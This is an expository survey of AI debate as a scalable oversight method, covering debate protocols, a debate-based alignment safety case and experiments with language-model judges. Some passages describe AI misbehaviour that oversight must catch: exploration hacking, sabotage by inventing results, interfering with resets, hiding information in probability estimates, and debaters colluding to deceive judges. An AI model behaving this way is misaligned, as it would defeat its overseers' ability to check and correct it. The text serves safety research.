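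Honest arguments can be long because the judge lacks the expert's concepts. An expert who has solved hundreds of physics problems may see an answer quickly but need many steps to justify it to a beginner. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* makes a similar point about AI systems: even when the form of a computation that an AI system can judge is short, the form that a human can judge may be too long to produce. (*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers recursive debate as a way round this, which brings back the problem of obfuscation.)

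In one of their examples, Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of an honest argument and already had about 30 claims. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to favour the honest debater on the smallest claims, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect. Even if a judge is 99.9 per cent sure of each step in a 1,000-step argument, the chance that every step is correct is only about 37 per cent, assuming the possible errors are independent.

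The judge could sometimes draw a conclusion from the opponent's failure to find a flaw. As with the sellers who kept quiet about their products, this works only if the judge knows that the opponent would have found any flaw. An honest debater may be unable to show this, or may know it only from experience it can't explain to the judge. When a reader suggested debating whether an argument was obfuscated, Barnes replied that an expert's reason for suspicion might be only a feeling that this approach would get messy.

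One safe option is to have the debaters write out their whole arguments and check every step. This limits debate to claims with arguments short enough to write out. In complexity theory, the limit for debaters with realistic computing power is MA, roughly the class of claims with a short proof that a judge can check using random choices. This is a much weaker guarantee than PSPACE or NEXP. Designers have since looked for protocols that keep debates short by accepting only arguments that still hold despite small errors.

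### From winning debates to safe behaviour

Even if honest debaters win, a developer still has to show that a system trained through debate will behave safely at work. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what showing this would require. A *safety case* gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe in its planned use. In the paper's example, an AI company uses an AI system to do research and wants to be sure that it will not sabotage the work, for instance by inventing results. The system works in a data centre that has no outside connection and that the company resets after each run.

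Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers. This differs from the label test, under which a player can be honest and wrong. Their argument has four steps:

| Step | Proposed support | What remains to be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to debate nearly as well as possible | Further training brings little improvement | That the system is not avoiding strategies that would win |
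| A system that debates this well gives few wrong answers | A proof about the debate protocol and tests of human judges | That the protocol works for the relevant questions and that judges make few systematic errors |
| The error rate stays low in use | Debates continue to assess the system's work, and training continues | That the company has set up this training correctly |
| A few errors cannot cause serious harm | The restricted data centre and repeated checks of each research paper | How many bad actions sabotage would take |

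The first step is vulnerable to *exploration hacking*, in which a system might deliberately avoid trying a good counterargument so that training does not reinforce it. Its performance would then stop improving, as if it had reached its best. Buhl and colleagues know of no reliable way to rule this out. One idea is to keep one debater unchanged and train its opponent further. If the unchanged debater's score does not fall much, that is some evidence that it had not been avoiding better strategies.

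The second step compares the debate with an imaginary procedure that follows up every possible argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each final point. It would take far too long to run, so the developer has to prove that a debate gives nearly the same answers. An obfuscated argument would break the proof, because the full procedure would expose a flaw that the debate might miss.

Buhl and colleagues relied on a new protocol, *prover-estimator debate*, to avoid this problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later corrected an error in the protocol's main theorem, which came from how an earlier preprint defined the arguments the theorem covers. A developer who builds a safety case on this protocol should therefore use the corrected definition.

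Even the full procedure might give wrong answers. It could reject a sound research decision that rests on experience rather than on an argument the system can spell out. It could also accept an argument that uses the same word in different senses. Cross-examination guards against this, but prover-estimator debate does not include it. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human judgements to be among the hardest parts. A debater can learn to exploit systematic mistakes in those judgements, although training averages out random ones.

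The last two steps depend on errors being spread out. Suppose sabotage takes 20 bad actions, each run involves 2,000 actions, and the system gets one action in 1,000 wrong. It then makes two errors per run on average, but over ten runs it could keep that average by making all 20 errors in one run. A developer therefore needs a limit on errors within each run. Buhl and colleagues rely on continued training and on resetting the data centre to prevent errors from building up, but they acknowledge that the system might interfere with the resets or coordinate between runs without communicating. They conclude that the whole argument is not strong with current techniques.

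*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes safety cases for AI alignment more broadly. Safety-critical industries use safety cases to reduce hazards throughout a system's life, but much of the alignment work tries to justify a system after developers have built it. The debate sketch partly avoids this criticism because it plans the system's training together with the conditions it will operate in.

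A system that gives correct answers can also do harm through what else it chooses to convey. Buhl and colleagues note that debates about whether a research paper is true may miss statements that are accurate but misleading. Holland and colleagues analyse a protocol in which a debater estimates the probability of each step and the judge checks a disputed estimate only to within a margin. The debater can shift its estimates slightly in one direction to pass on information about an unrelated question, without reducing its chance of winning. Each shift reveals little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking several rounds together for a persistent bias. This would limit how much information the estimates could carry, but the debater could still choose which true arguments to present.

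## Choosing an AI debate protocol that honest debaters can afford

The theorem behind the original debate proposal assumes that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. Real systems have limits, which a liar can exploit with an obfuscated argument. Researchers have since designed protocols that require less computing power from the honest debater, but these either accept fewer kinds of argument or give a weaker guarantee. A designer therefore has to weigh how much computing power each protocol requires of an honest debater against the true claims it would reject.

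### Writing out every step

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates in which an honest debater needs little more computing power than the task itself takes, even if the liar's power is unlimited. In their simplest protocol, the claimant says that it has carried out a task and reached a certain result. The debate goes like this:

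1. The claimant states how things stood halfway through the work.
2. The challenger says which half contains a mistake.
3. They repeat this with the disputed half until only one step is left, and the judge checks it.

Each round halves the work in dispute, so a task with a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The debate about prime numbers worked similarly, but the challenger there might have been unable to tell which half was wrong. Here the challenger can always find out by redoing the work from the last agreed point.

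Another version needs only one challenge. The claimant writes out every step, the challenger points to one, and the judge checks that step without reading the rest.

Both versions assume that the same question always gets the same answer from a human. A longer version allows for disagreement between people. At each step that needs human judgement, the claimant states how likely a person is to say yes, and a random draw with that probability settles the step. Both debaters contribute to the random number, so neither can fix it. The challenger may stop the debate and dispute one probability. For example, an AI system reviewing research on caffeine and learning might leave out a study because, it says, 75 per cent of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If the challenger disputes this, human raters look at the study, and the claimant wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough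 to 75 per cent. (This is the margin that a debater can use to pass on hidden information, as Holland and colleagues showed.)

This version works well only if small changes in people's judgements have a small effect on the result. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors measure this with a number K. If each judgement's probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result changes by less than K times that amount. Suppose a plan succeeds only if 1,000 judgements all come out as yes. If each has a 99.9 per cent chance, the plan succeeds 37 per cent of the time, but if each has a 99.8 per cent chance, it succeeds only 14 per cent of the time. A drop of 0.1 percentage points in each judgement lowers the plan's chance of success by about 23 points, so K is more than 200.

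The number of human judgements grows with the square of K but not with the length of the task. Even with K = 1, the figures in the published protocol come to about 20 million samples of human judgement for one disputed step. With that many samples, an honest claimant is guaranteed to win only three debates in five on average, and a dishonest one can win up to two in five, so the developer has to repeat the debate and go by the majority.

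The main limit of all these versions is that the debaters have to work through the whole task in steps a person could check. For a large program, the claimant would have to explain why every part works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. The claimant may come up with its own plan but must justify it in the same detail. The protocol does not support an expert's hunch that cannot be written out this way, even if the hunch is right.

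### How little the judge has to read

Because human time is limited, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) examines how many bits of the question and the debate a judge has to read. It treats a computation as a network of simple logical operations with two inputs each. The claimant writes down the result of every operation, and the challenger gives the position of one that is wrong. The judge reads that position, the disputed result and its two inputs. With *m* operations, this takes log₂ *m* + 3 bits, or about 23 bits for a million operations.

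The debaters can treat the judge's own reasoning in the same way. The claimant writes out what the judge would have worked out from the whole debate, and the challenger points to a mistake in it. This leads to the main theorem, that a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly. This class is PSPACE plus a fixed sheet of extra information for each question length. In theory, then, a judge who reads very little of the debate can settle any question that a judge who reads all of it can.

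If the answer depends on every bit of an *n*-bit question, the judge must read at least log₂ *n* bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. Letting the judge choose at random what to read can lower this minimum by no more than three bits. The judge may need to read more than 20 bits, although the paper's conclusion says that around 20 are enough however complex the problem is. If the judge would otherwise have needed a trillion operations to evaluate the debate, the protocol could require 43 bits, which is still very little.

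The theorem again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and nobody knows yet whether the judge's work stays this small without that assumption. The debaters also need to know exactly how the judge reasons, and they don't know this if the judge is a person. For a designer, the result mainly suggests that the honest debater's computing power is more likely to be the limiting factor than the judge's reading time.

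### Putting probabilities on subclaims

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' *prover-estimator debate* gives the debaters different roles, so that nobody has to write out the whole argument or find the flaw in it. The *prover* answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The *estimator* assigns probabilities to the subclaims, separately and in combination. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and splits it in turn. After the last round, a person checks one small claim. If the prover was right about the direction of the estimator's error, it gains in proportion to the size of the error.

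The estimator's job is like that of a code reviewer who can't find the bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for more tests there.

Take the earlier obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps, one of them false. The prover splits it into ten parts, then one of those into ten, and so on:

1. The estimator says that the main claim is false, that exactly one of the ten parts is false, and that each part is 90 per cent likely to be true.
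2. When the prover splits one of the parts, the estimator says that each of the new parts is 99 per cent likely to be true.
3. After another split, it says that each single step is 99.9 per cent likely to be true.
4. The prover picks a step and says that 99.9 per cent is too low. If the step is true, the prover gains 0.001. If it is false, the prover loses 0.999.

The step is true 999 times in 1,000, so the prover's average gain is zero. Under the earlier rules, the same argument would have won 999 debates in 1,000. The estimator's numbers must also agree from one round to the next, because the prover gains by pointing out any inconsistency.

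The protocol also has to protect honest provers. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true and a dishonest estimator gives the same numbers as before. The prover now gains 0.001 every time, but it loses the reward it would have received if the estimator had accepted its answer at the start. That reward is 1/ρ^(*d* + 1), where *d* is the number of times the prover splits a claim and the developer sets ρ. With ρ = 10 the reward is 0.0001, so the estimator loses more by lying than it saves. With ρ = 4 the reward is about 0.004, so the estimator does better by lying.

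The developer should therefore set ρ to match the arguments that honest provers will use. An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. When ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. (The corrected definition mentioned earlier limits the chance of error in each subclaim taken alone. The mistaken one used the chance of error given the answers to other subclaims.)

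If an argument is less stable than ρ allows, a true claim may lose. False claims still fail on average, whether or not the arguments for them are stable. Unstable arguments therefore tend to make the protocol less useful rather than less safe. An honest prover must also be able to answer every subclaim that comes up.

The guarantee applies to the average payoff over many questions. An honest prover with stable arguments can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d* + 1). If the estimator plays well, a prover that answers only 90 per cent of questions correctly gets at most 90 per cent of that, plus a small error term. The developer can therefore judge the prover's accuracy from its average payoff, but the payoff on any single question may be misleading. With ρ = 4 and three splits, the payoff for full honesty is 1/256, and answering one question in ten wrongly reduces it by only about 0.0004.

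The estimator's numbers can be wrong, as long as this particular prover can't improve on them. If the prover learns to recognise false steps, the estimator may need new numbers. Game theorists call the result a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other chooses its best reply. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors recommend training the estimator several times for each round of prover training, so that the prover always faces something close to the best reply.

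A good estimator provably exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover. But the procedure for constructing it needs the correct answers to the subclaims, so a developer can't run it and has to hope that training finds a similar estimator. The bound on the estimator's size also contains the factor 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims per split, because the estimator assigns a probability to every combination of answers. That factor is about a billion for 10 subclaims and a 90-digit number for 99 subclaims.

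Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied that the technical work impressed her but shouldn't greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

### Fractional block sensitivity

Li and colleagues designed a protocol for the same class of stable arguments that works for each individual question and doesn't require the honest side to adapt to its opponent. The protocol uses a quantity called *fractional block sensitivity*, which measures how well a decisive mistake can be hidden in an argument.

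The claimant splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. Both sides agree in advance on a rule for deriving the claim from the subclaims, such as a majority vote. A set of the claimant's answers is *sensitive* if reversing all of them would reverse the conclusion. When the conclusion is wrong, the claimant's wrong answers form a sensitive set, because correcting them gives the right conclusion. The challenger doesn't know which answers are wrong, so it needs a way of choosing what to check that has a good chance of including at least one answer from any given sensitive set.

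To find one, the challenger gives each subclaim *i* a weight *t*ᵢ that is zero or more. The weights in every sensitive set must add up to at least 1. The smallest possible total of all the weights is the fractional block sensitivity:

fbs = min Σ *t*ᵢ, where Σ *t*ᵢ over each sensitive set is at least 1.

The challenger then picks one subclaim at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Every sensitive set has at least 1/fbs of the total weight, so the challenger picks a wrong answer with at least that probability.

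In the earlier example of the 99 papers, if the claim is false, the claimant must have misreported at least 17 of the 66 papers counted as support. The challenger gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 no weight. The weights add up to 66/17, or about 3.9, and the reciprocal is the one-in-four chance of finding a lie. For any large number of papers, if the claimant says that two thirds support a false claim, at least a sixth of all the papers must be misreported. The chance of finding a lie is then 1/6 divided by 2/3, or 1/4, so the fractional block sensitivity is 4.

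If the claimant counts only 50 papers as support, each needs a weight of 1, because reversing any one reverses the majority. The table shows how quickly this improves as the majority grows. The last column assumes that the challenger has to get through three levels of subclaims with the same majority at each level.

| Papers said to support the claim, out of 99 | Fewest misreported if the claim is false | Fractional block sensitivity | Average number of debates to expose the lie, at most |
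|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 125,000 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | 770 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 | 162 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 59 |
| 80 | 31 | 2.6 | 17 |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | 8 |

The weights can differ. Suppose a claim also requires that one particular experiment worked. That experiment gets a weight of 1 because it could overturn the conclusion by itself, while each of the 66 papers keeps its weight of 1/17. The weights total about 4.9, so the challenger should check the experiment about one time in five and each paper about one time in 83. If it picked from all 67 with equal probability, it would find a false report of the experiment only once in 67 debates.

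An argument that depends on a single fact has a fractional block sensitivity of 1, because the challenger knows where to look. An argument takes a lot of work to check when it has many places where one mistake would be decisive.

### The protocol step by step

The designer chooses the number of levels, *d*, and a limit on sensitivity, ρ. The debate then works as follows:

1. The claimant answers the question.
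2. It splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. If these answers don't support the claim under the agreed rule, it loses.
3. The challenger calculates the fractional block sensitivity. If this is above ρ, the claimant loses.
4. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim at random, using the weights. This becomes the new claim, and the debate returns to step 2.
5. After *d* splits, a person checks the remaining claim. The claimant wins if its answer was right.

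If the claimant's answer at one level is wrong, the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a wrong answer at the next. A false opening answer therefore leads to defeat with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

If each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, a full check would cover 99³ = 970,299 final claims. If ρ is 4, each debate has at least a 1 in 64 (4³) chance of exposing a liar. Repeating the debate 293 times raises that chance to 99 per cent and requires only 293 human judgements, one about a final claim in each debate.

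If the human judge is very reliable, the developer can reject an answer after a single defeat, because an honest claimant with a suitable argument wins every time. But if the judge makes a careless mistake in 1 per cent of checks, an honest claimant has only about a 5 per cent chance of winning all 293 debates. Even with a mistake in one check out of 1,000, the claimant would lose at least one debate about a quarter of the time. A developer who expects such mistakes should compare the share of defeats with the judge's usual error rate instead of rejecting the answer after one defeat. This comparison works only if the error rate is well below 1 in 64.

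The honest claimant has to answer up to 99 subclaims at each level, or up to 297 per debate. The honest challenger doesn't have to answer any, because it only needs to understand the argument's structure well enough to calculate the weights. This is easy for a majority vote, since all the papers the claimant counts as support get the same weight. For an arbitrary rule, the number of sensitive sets can grow exponentially with the number of subclaims, so designers should prefer simple rules. People also have to be able to confirm at each level that the subclaims settle the claim.

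### Why honesty is a dominant strategy

In prover-estimator debate, the estimator's best numbers depend on how the prover plays. In the protocol of Li and his co-authors, neither side has to guess what its opponent will do, as under the strategy-proof rules for argument graphs. The challenger calculates its weights from the answers it is given, using the same method whether or not the claimant knows which answers are false. An honest claimant needs no information about the challenger, because true answers survive whatever the challenger picks. Li and his co-authors expect this independence to make training more stable.

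The challenger's strategy of picking a paper at random is only approximately dominant. In a single debate, a challenger who knows which paper is misreported does better by picking that one. After enough debates, this advantage almost disappears, because random picking is also nearly certain to expose the lie.

An honest claimant needs a stable argument. Suppose 60 of the 99 papers support a claim, so the claim is true, but ρ is 4, which requires a claimant to report at least 66 supporting papers. A claimant that honestly reports 60 loses immediately. One that reports 66 gives six false answers, but its chance of being caught in a one-level debate is only 1 in 11. In a single debate, exaggerating the evidence for a true claim therefore works better than describing it accurately. Over 50 debates, the chance of being caught at least once is more than 99 per cent. A developer who uses this protocol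 should repeat the debates and let a claimant say that its evidence is too evenly divided, without counting that as a defeat.

### What better rules cannot achieve

Li and his co-authors also prove that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers. Suppose the best available argument has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ at every split, and all the final claims are different. To give the right verdict with 90 per cent probability, the judge and an honest challenger together need at least 0.8 × ρ^*d* human judgements. With ρ = 4 and three levels (*d* = 3), they need at least 52.

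If a challenger and judge look at only ten final claims, then whatever method they use, there is a set of final answers that would change the conclusion if reversed, and they have at most a 10 in 64 chance of looking at any of them. If someone reversed those answers, the challenger and judge would usually see no difference and reach the same verdict, which would now be wrong.

The count includes judgements that the challenger predicts as well as those it gets from people, so doubly-efficient debate doesn't contradict the result. In that protocol, the judge checks only one step, but the challenger has already worked through the whole task.

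The bound rules out improvements from extra rounds or a different order of speaking. The claimant could still find a less sensitive argument for the same claim. The bound also wouldn't apply if the debaters could use information about human judgement other than the answers people give. In classical complexity theory, a verifier can gain a great deal from access to the program it is checking, but nobody has the program for a person's judgement.

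### Matching the protocol to the argument

Some true claims have only arguments that are too sensitive. A mathematical proof with 1,000 steps fails if any step is false, so every step must be checked, however the claimant divides the proof. The four-switch lamp from the discussion of feature debates has the same problem, because flipping any switch turns the lamp on or off. Claims about narrow majorities have it too, which is why a close election may require a full recount.

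A short proof can still pass. If four subclaims must all be true, the fractional block sensitivity is 4. Three levels of such splits make a 64-step proof, which is about as hard to check as three levels of 99 papers with two thirds in favour. For longer proofs, the claimant could write out all the steps and use doubly-efficient debate. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors also suggest requiring computer-checkable proofs for mathematical subclaims and leaving debate for claims based on uncertain evidence.

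Redundancy can make a sensitive argument more stable. If a conclusion depends on one person's judgement, the developer can ask several people and take a majority vote, so that a single mistake no longer matters.

When an argument is robust enough, the second debater may be unnecessary. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) points out that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, at least one of them truthful, and replaces the opponent with random checks. In outline, a single AI system commits to all the human judgements it says it relied on, so that it can't change them later, and proves that its result follows from them. The verifier then checks a few of those judgements at random. This works if the result would stay the same even when a small share of the judgements were wrong. The number of checks needed is inversely proportional to that share, so a result that can tolerate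 1 per cent of wrong judgements needs twice as many checks as one that can tolerate 2 per cent, however long the task is.

Without a second debater, the developer needs a precise program for the task from the start, whereas Li's claimant can divide its argument as the debate proceeds. Chen et al.'s condition also applies equally to every judgement, so the argument with one crucial experiment and 99 papers would fail it.

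| Protocol | Work for the honest side | Guarantee | Suitable arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Find the false part of any argument | Every question, with unlimited computing power | Any argument that debaters with unlimited power could follow |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Carry out the whole task, in steps a person could check | Every question, even against a liar with unlimited power | Those short enough to write out |
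| Prover-estimator debate | The prover answers the subclaims, and the estimator gives probabilities that this prover can't improve on | On average over many questions | Stable ones with few subclaims per split |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | The claimant answers the subclaims, and the challenger calculates weights | Every question, after enough repetitions | Stable ones, including those with many subclaims |
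| Single AI system with random checks | Carry out the whole task and prove that the result follows | Every question | Those with a fixed program and no crucial single judgement |

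## Testing honest and dishonest debaters with language models

The guarantees for these protocols depend on debaters playing well and judges rarely making mistakes about small claims. Researchers study how real debaters and judges behave by running debates between language models on questions with known answers and counting how often the debater arguing for the correct answer wins.

### Three measures of success

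A basic experiment has four steps:

1. Choose questions that each have one correct answer and one plausible wrong answer.
2. Tell one debater to defend the correct answer and the other to defend the wrong one.
3. Put the judge at a disadvantage, either by using a weaker judge or by hiding something the debaters can see, such as the text that the question is about.
4. Show the judge the debate and ask which answer is correct.

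The judge should also answer without a debate, which shows how accurate it is without help. Most experimenters add another comparison, *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. They usually make the adviser defend the wrong answer half the time.

This comparison can make debate look better than it is. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about these experiments, mentions an AI judge that believed its adviser about 90 per cent of the time. Such a judge is right in 90 per cent of the cases where the adviser defends the truth and 10 per cent of the others, which averages to 50 per cent. A debate could beat that score just by showing the judge that someone disagrees. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) also includes a fairer comparison, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend.

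Three measures of success are easy to confuse:

- *Judge accuracy* is the share of verdicts that are correct.
- *The honest side's win rate* is the share of debates won by the debater who defends the truth.
- *The effect of persuasiveness* is the change in either figure as debaters get better at winning.

If one debater defends the correct answer and the other a wrong one, the judge's accuracy equals the honest side's win rate. The two can differ when debaters choose their own answers, because both may choose the same one, and then the verdict can be right or wrong but neither side wins. Neither measure by itself shows how well the judge recognises false answers. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions, 90 of them correctly, a critic attacks every answer, and the judge always sides with the system. Both measures are then 90 per cent, even though the judge accepted all ten false answers.

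Researchers need to measure persuasiveness separately because a more persuasive debater wins more often on either side. Suppose training raises a debater's win rate against a fixed opponent from 60 to 80 per cent when it defends the truth, and from 40 to 70 per cent when it defends a falsehood. The debater has become more persuasive, but its win rate has risen more for falsehoods than for the truth. Researchers often express persuasiveness as an *Elo rating*, as in chess, where a lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 per cent.

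### Debates about a hidden text

Most early experiments used QuALITY, a reading test with long passages. *Two-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) states its result in its title. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported more success with longer debates between skilled human debaters, who could quote from the passage that the judges could not see. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after a consultancy. Debate had no such advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters.

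In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found that debates between language models made judges more accurate. AI judges who could not see the passage were right 76 per cent of the time after a debate and 48 per cent without one, while human judges were right 88 and 60 per cent of the time. Accuracy also rose as the debaters became more persuasive. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) reports the same relationship for debaters whose prompts evolved through tournaments. Judge accuracy rose along with the debaters' average rating, which increased by about 100 to 150 points in the first five rounds of selection.

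These results are weaker evidence about reasoning than they seem, because the honest debater can quote supporting text from a passage hidden from the judge, and a liar cannot match that evidence. The advantage of debate shrinks when the judge can read the passage too. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge sees the whole question. In those tests, debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

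### Stronger debaters and stronger judges

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues measured how the capability gap between judge and debaters affects the result. They had models of different strengths play both roles and gave each model one Elo rating as a judge and another as a debater. They compared both ratings with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

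Engels and colleagues found that on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, more capable models were better judges but, as debaters, were no better at defeating judges. The pattern was similar on QuALITY and on PrOntoQA, a logic test. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, extra capability made little difference to ratings in either role. Debate compared well with another of their games, in which one model hides malicious code in a program and another inspects it, because extra capability helped the attacker more than the inspector.

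They expected the debaters' ratings to stay flat because a stronger liar also faces a stronger opponent. The result doesn't cover a strong liar who debates a weaker honest system. It also depends on the debaters really competing, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might work together to deceive the judge.

The best-known figure for debate in "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight", 51.7 per cent, is the estimated chance that a chain of oversight succeeds, not a measure of judge accuracy. In the chain, a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. The estimate is for a total gap of 400 points of general rating, and every step has to succeed. A judge who guessed between two answers would pass a single step half the time, so the figure is no reason for confidence.

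Weak judges are vulnerable to confident falsehoods. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) tested five small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Even the smaller ones could argue for false claims so forcefully that the judge chose the wrong answer with high confidence. But the test favoured the dishonest side by setting a persuasive speaker against a neutral one and allowing only a single turn, with no replies. The judge also came from the same model family as the speakers.

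### When a critic helps

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that would predict when debate helps. A *proposer* answered a question, a *critic* agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge who could see the whole question decided whether the answer was right. Neither debater was assigned a side. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles.

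They scored the judge with *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones. A judge that accepts every answer gets a poor score even if most answers are correct. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how many more points the judge scored with debate than with consultancy.

| Debater | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Gain from debate |
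|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% | 65% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% | 52% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% | 59% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |

A large gap in problem-solving ability between critic and judge was not enough to produce a benefit, since the second pair had a wider gap than the first but gained nothing. In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at this. These judges also checked much less after the critic had spoken, and tended to summarise its objection as if it were testimony.

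Debate helped mostly by leading the judge to reject more wrong answers. In the three successful pairs, it lowered the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, so a developer could save money by asking for only one critique. Before relying on a critic, the developer should test it and the judge separately on answers of known quality. The condition is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs, and the first pair gained only 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.

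Nobody in this experiment had to lie, so it shows only how well a critic catches honest mistakes. The same limit applies to protocols that replace competition with cooperation. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that, with weak judges, having two AI systems resolve their disagreements together beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. Cooperation may be the better choice when both systems are sincere, but if they are not, rewarding them for agreement brings back the risk of collusion that Irving and colleagues warned about.

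### Judges who start with the wrong belief

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct a judge who is already mistaken. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about ten developments in science and technology. One pair was about American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Someone who thinks such aircraft never existed will probably choose the false statement, that the policy concentrated on exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated the pair, each taking three turns of up to 100 words.

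The human experiments had 507 participants, about half of whom began with the wrong general belief. Among those who judged an ordinary debate, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. Among those who questioned a single adviser, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

Debate corrected many of the judges' mistaken beliefs, and the improvement is statistically significant, but their final accuracy was still low. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 right afterwards. Tossing a coin 92 times would give at least 53 right answers about one time in eleven. The difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could also easily be due to chance in groups of this size.

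Carro and colleagues got higher accuracy by using the judges' confidence in two simple ways. When they kept only the verdicts of judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after the debate, 74 per cent were correct. When they combined several judges' verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, the combined verdicts were correct 45.8 per cent of the time before the debate and 65.3 per cent afterwards. Letting the judges discuss the debate together did not improve accuracy.

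AI judges did not benefit consistently. The next table gives their accuracy when nobody had given them a belief to start from.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. These judges probably knew many of the facts from their training, so they could learn little from a debate and might be misled by it. The AI judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues had much more to gain because they could not know what was in the hidden passage. Carro and colleagues also suggest that debate works best when the gap in capability between judge and debaters is moderate. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters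 in capability, and Gemma too weak to evaluate their arguments. Human judges did benefit, although the gap between them and the debaters was presumably the largest. Carro and colleagues call their interpretation tentative because they did not vary the gap directly.

Carro and colleagues then instructed AI judges to start from a true or a false general belief. Debate barely changed Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy, which went from 52.3 to 50.8 per cent, but it reinforced what each group of judges already believed. Accuracy rose from 91.4 to 93.4 per cent among judges with a true belief and fell from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent among those with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better, because its misinformed judges improved from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent, although four in five still chose the falsehood.

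A panel of judges helped only if its members differed. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, correct judges in the minority abandoned their view during discussion in 16.5 per cent of cases, while mistaken judges in the minority adopted the correct view in only 8.6 per cent. In panels that mixed several models and personas, these rates were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent, respectively. This supports the earlier warning that a vote does not help when judges share a bias.

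*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) studied people's judgements of disputed claims about COVID-19, with equal attention to true and false ones. Debate improved their accuracy too, though by less than in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, whose judges were less accurate to begin with. A further test used only AI judges and 184 claims about the climate. About 80 per cent of these claims were true, so the judges' accuracy has to be compared with the 80 per cent or so that a judge would score by accepting every claim, not with 50 per cent.

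Having no opposing debater is most dangerous when people are unsure. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) measured how well a single adviser could change people's minds. AI advisers were less able to convince people of a falsehood if they were already confident of the truth. When people had little confidence, true and false claims were equally persuasive. People who oversee a more capable system will often have little confidence.

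### Training debaters to win

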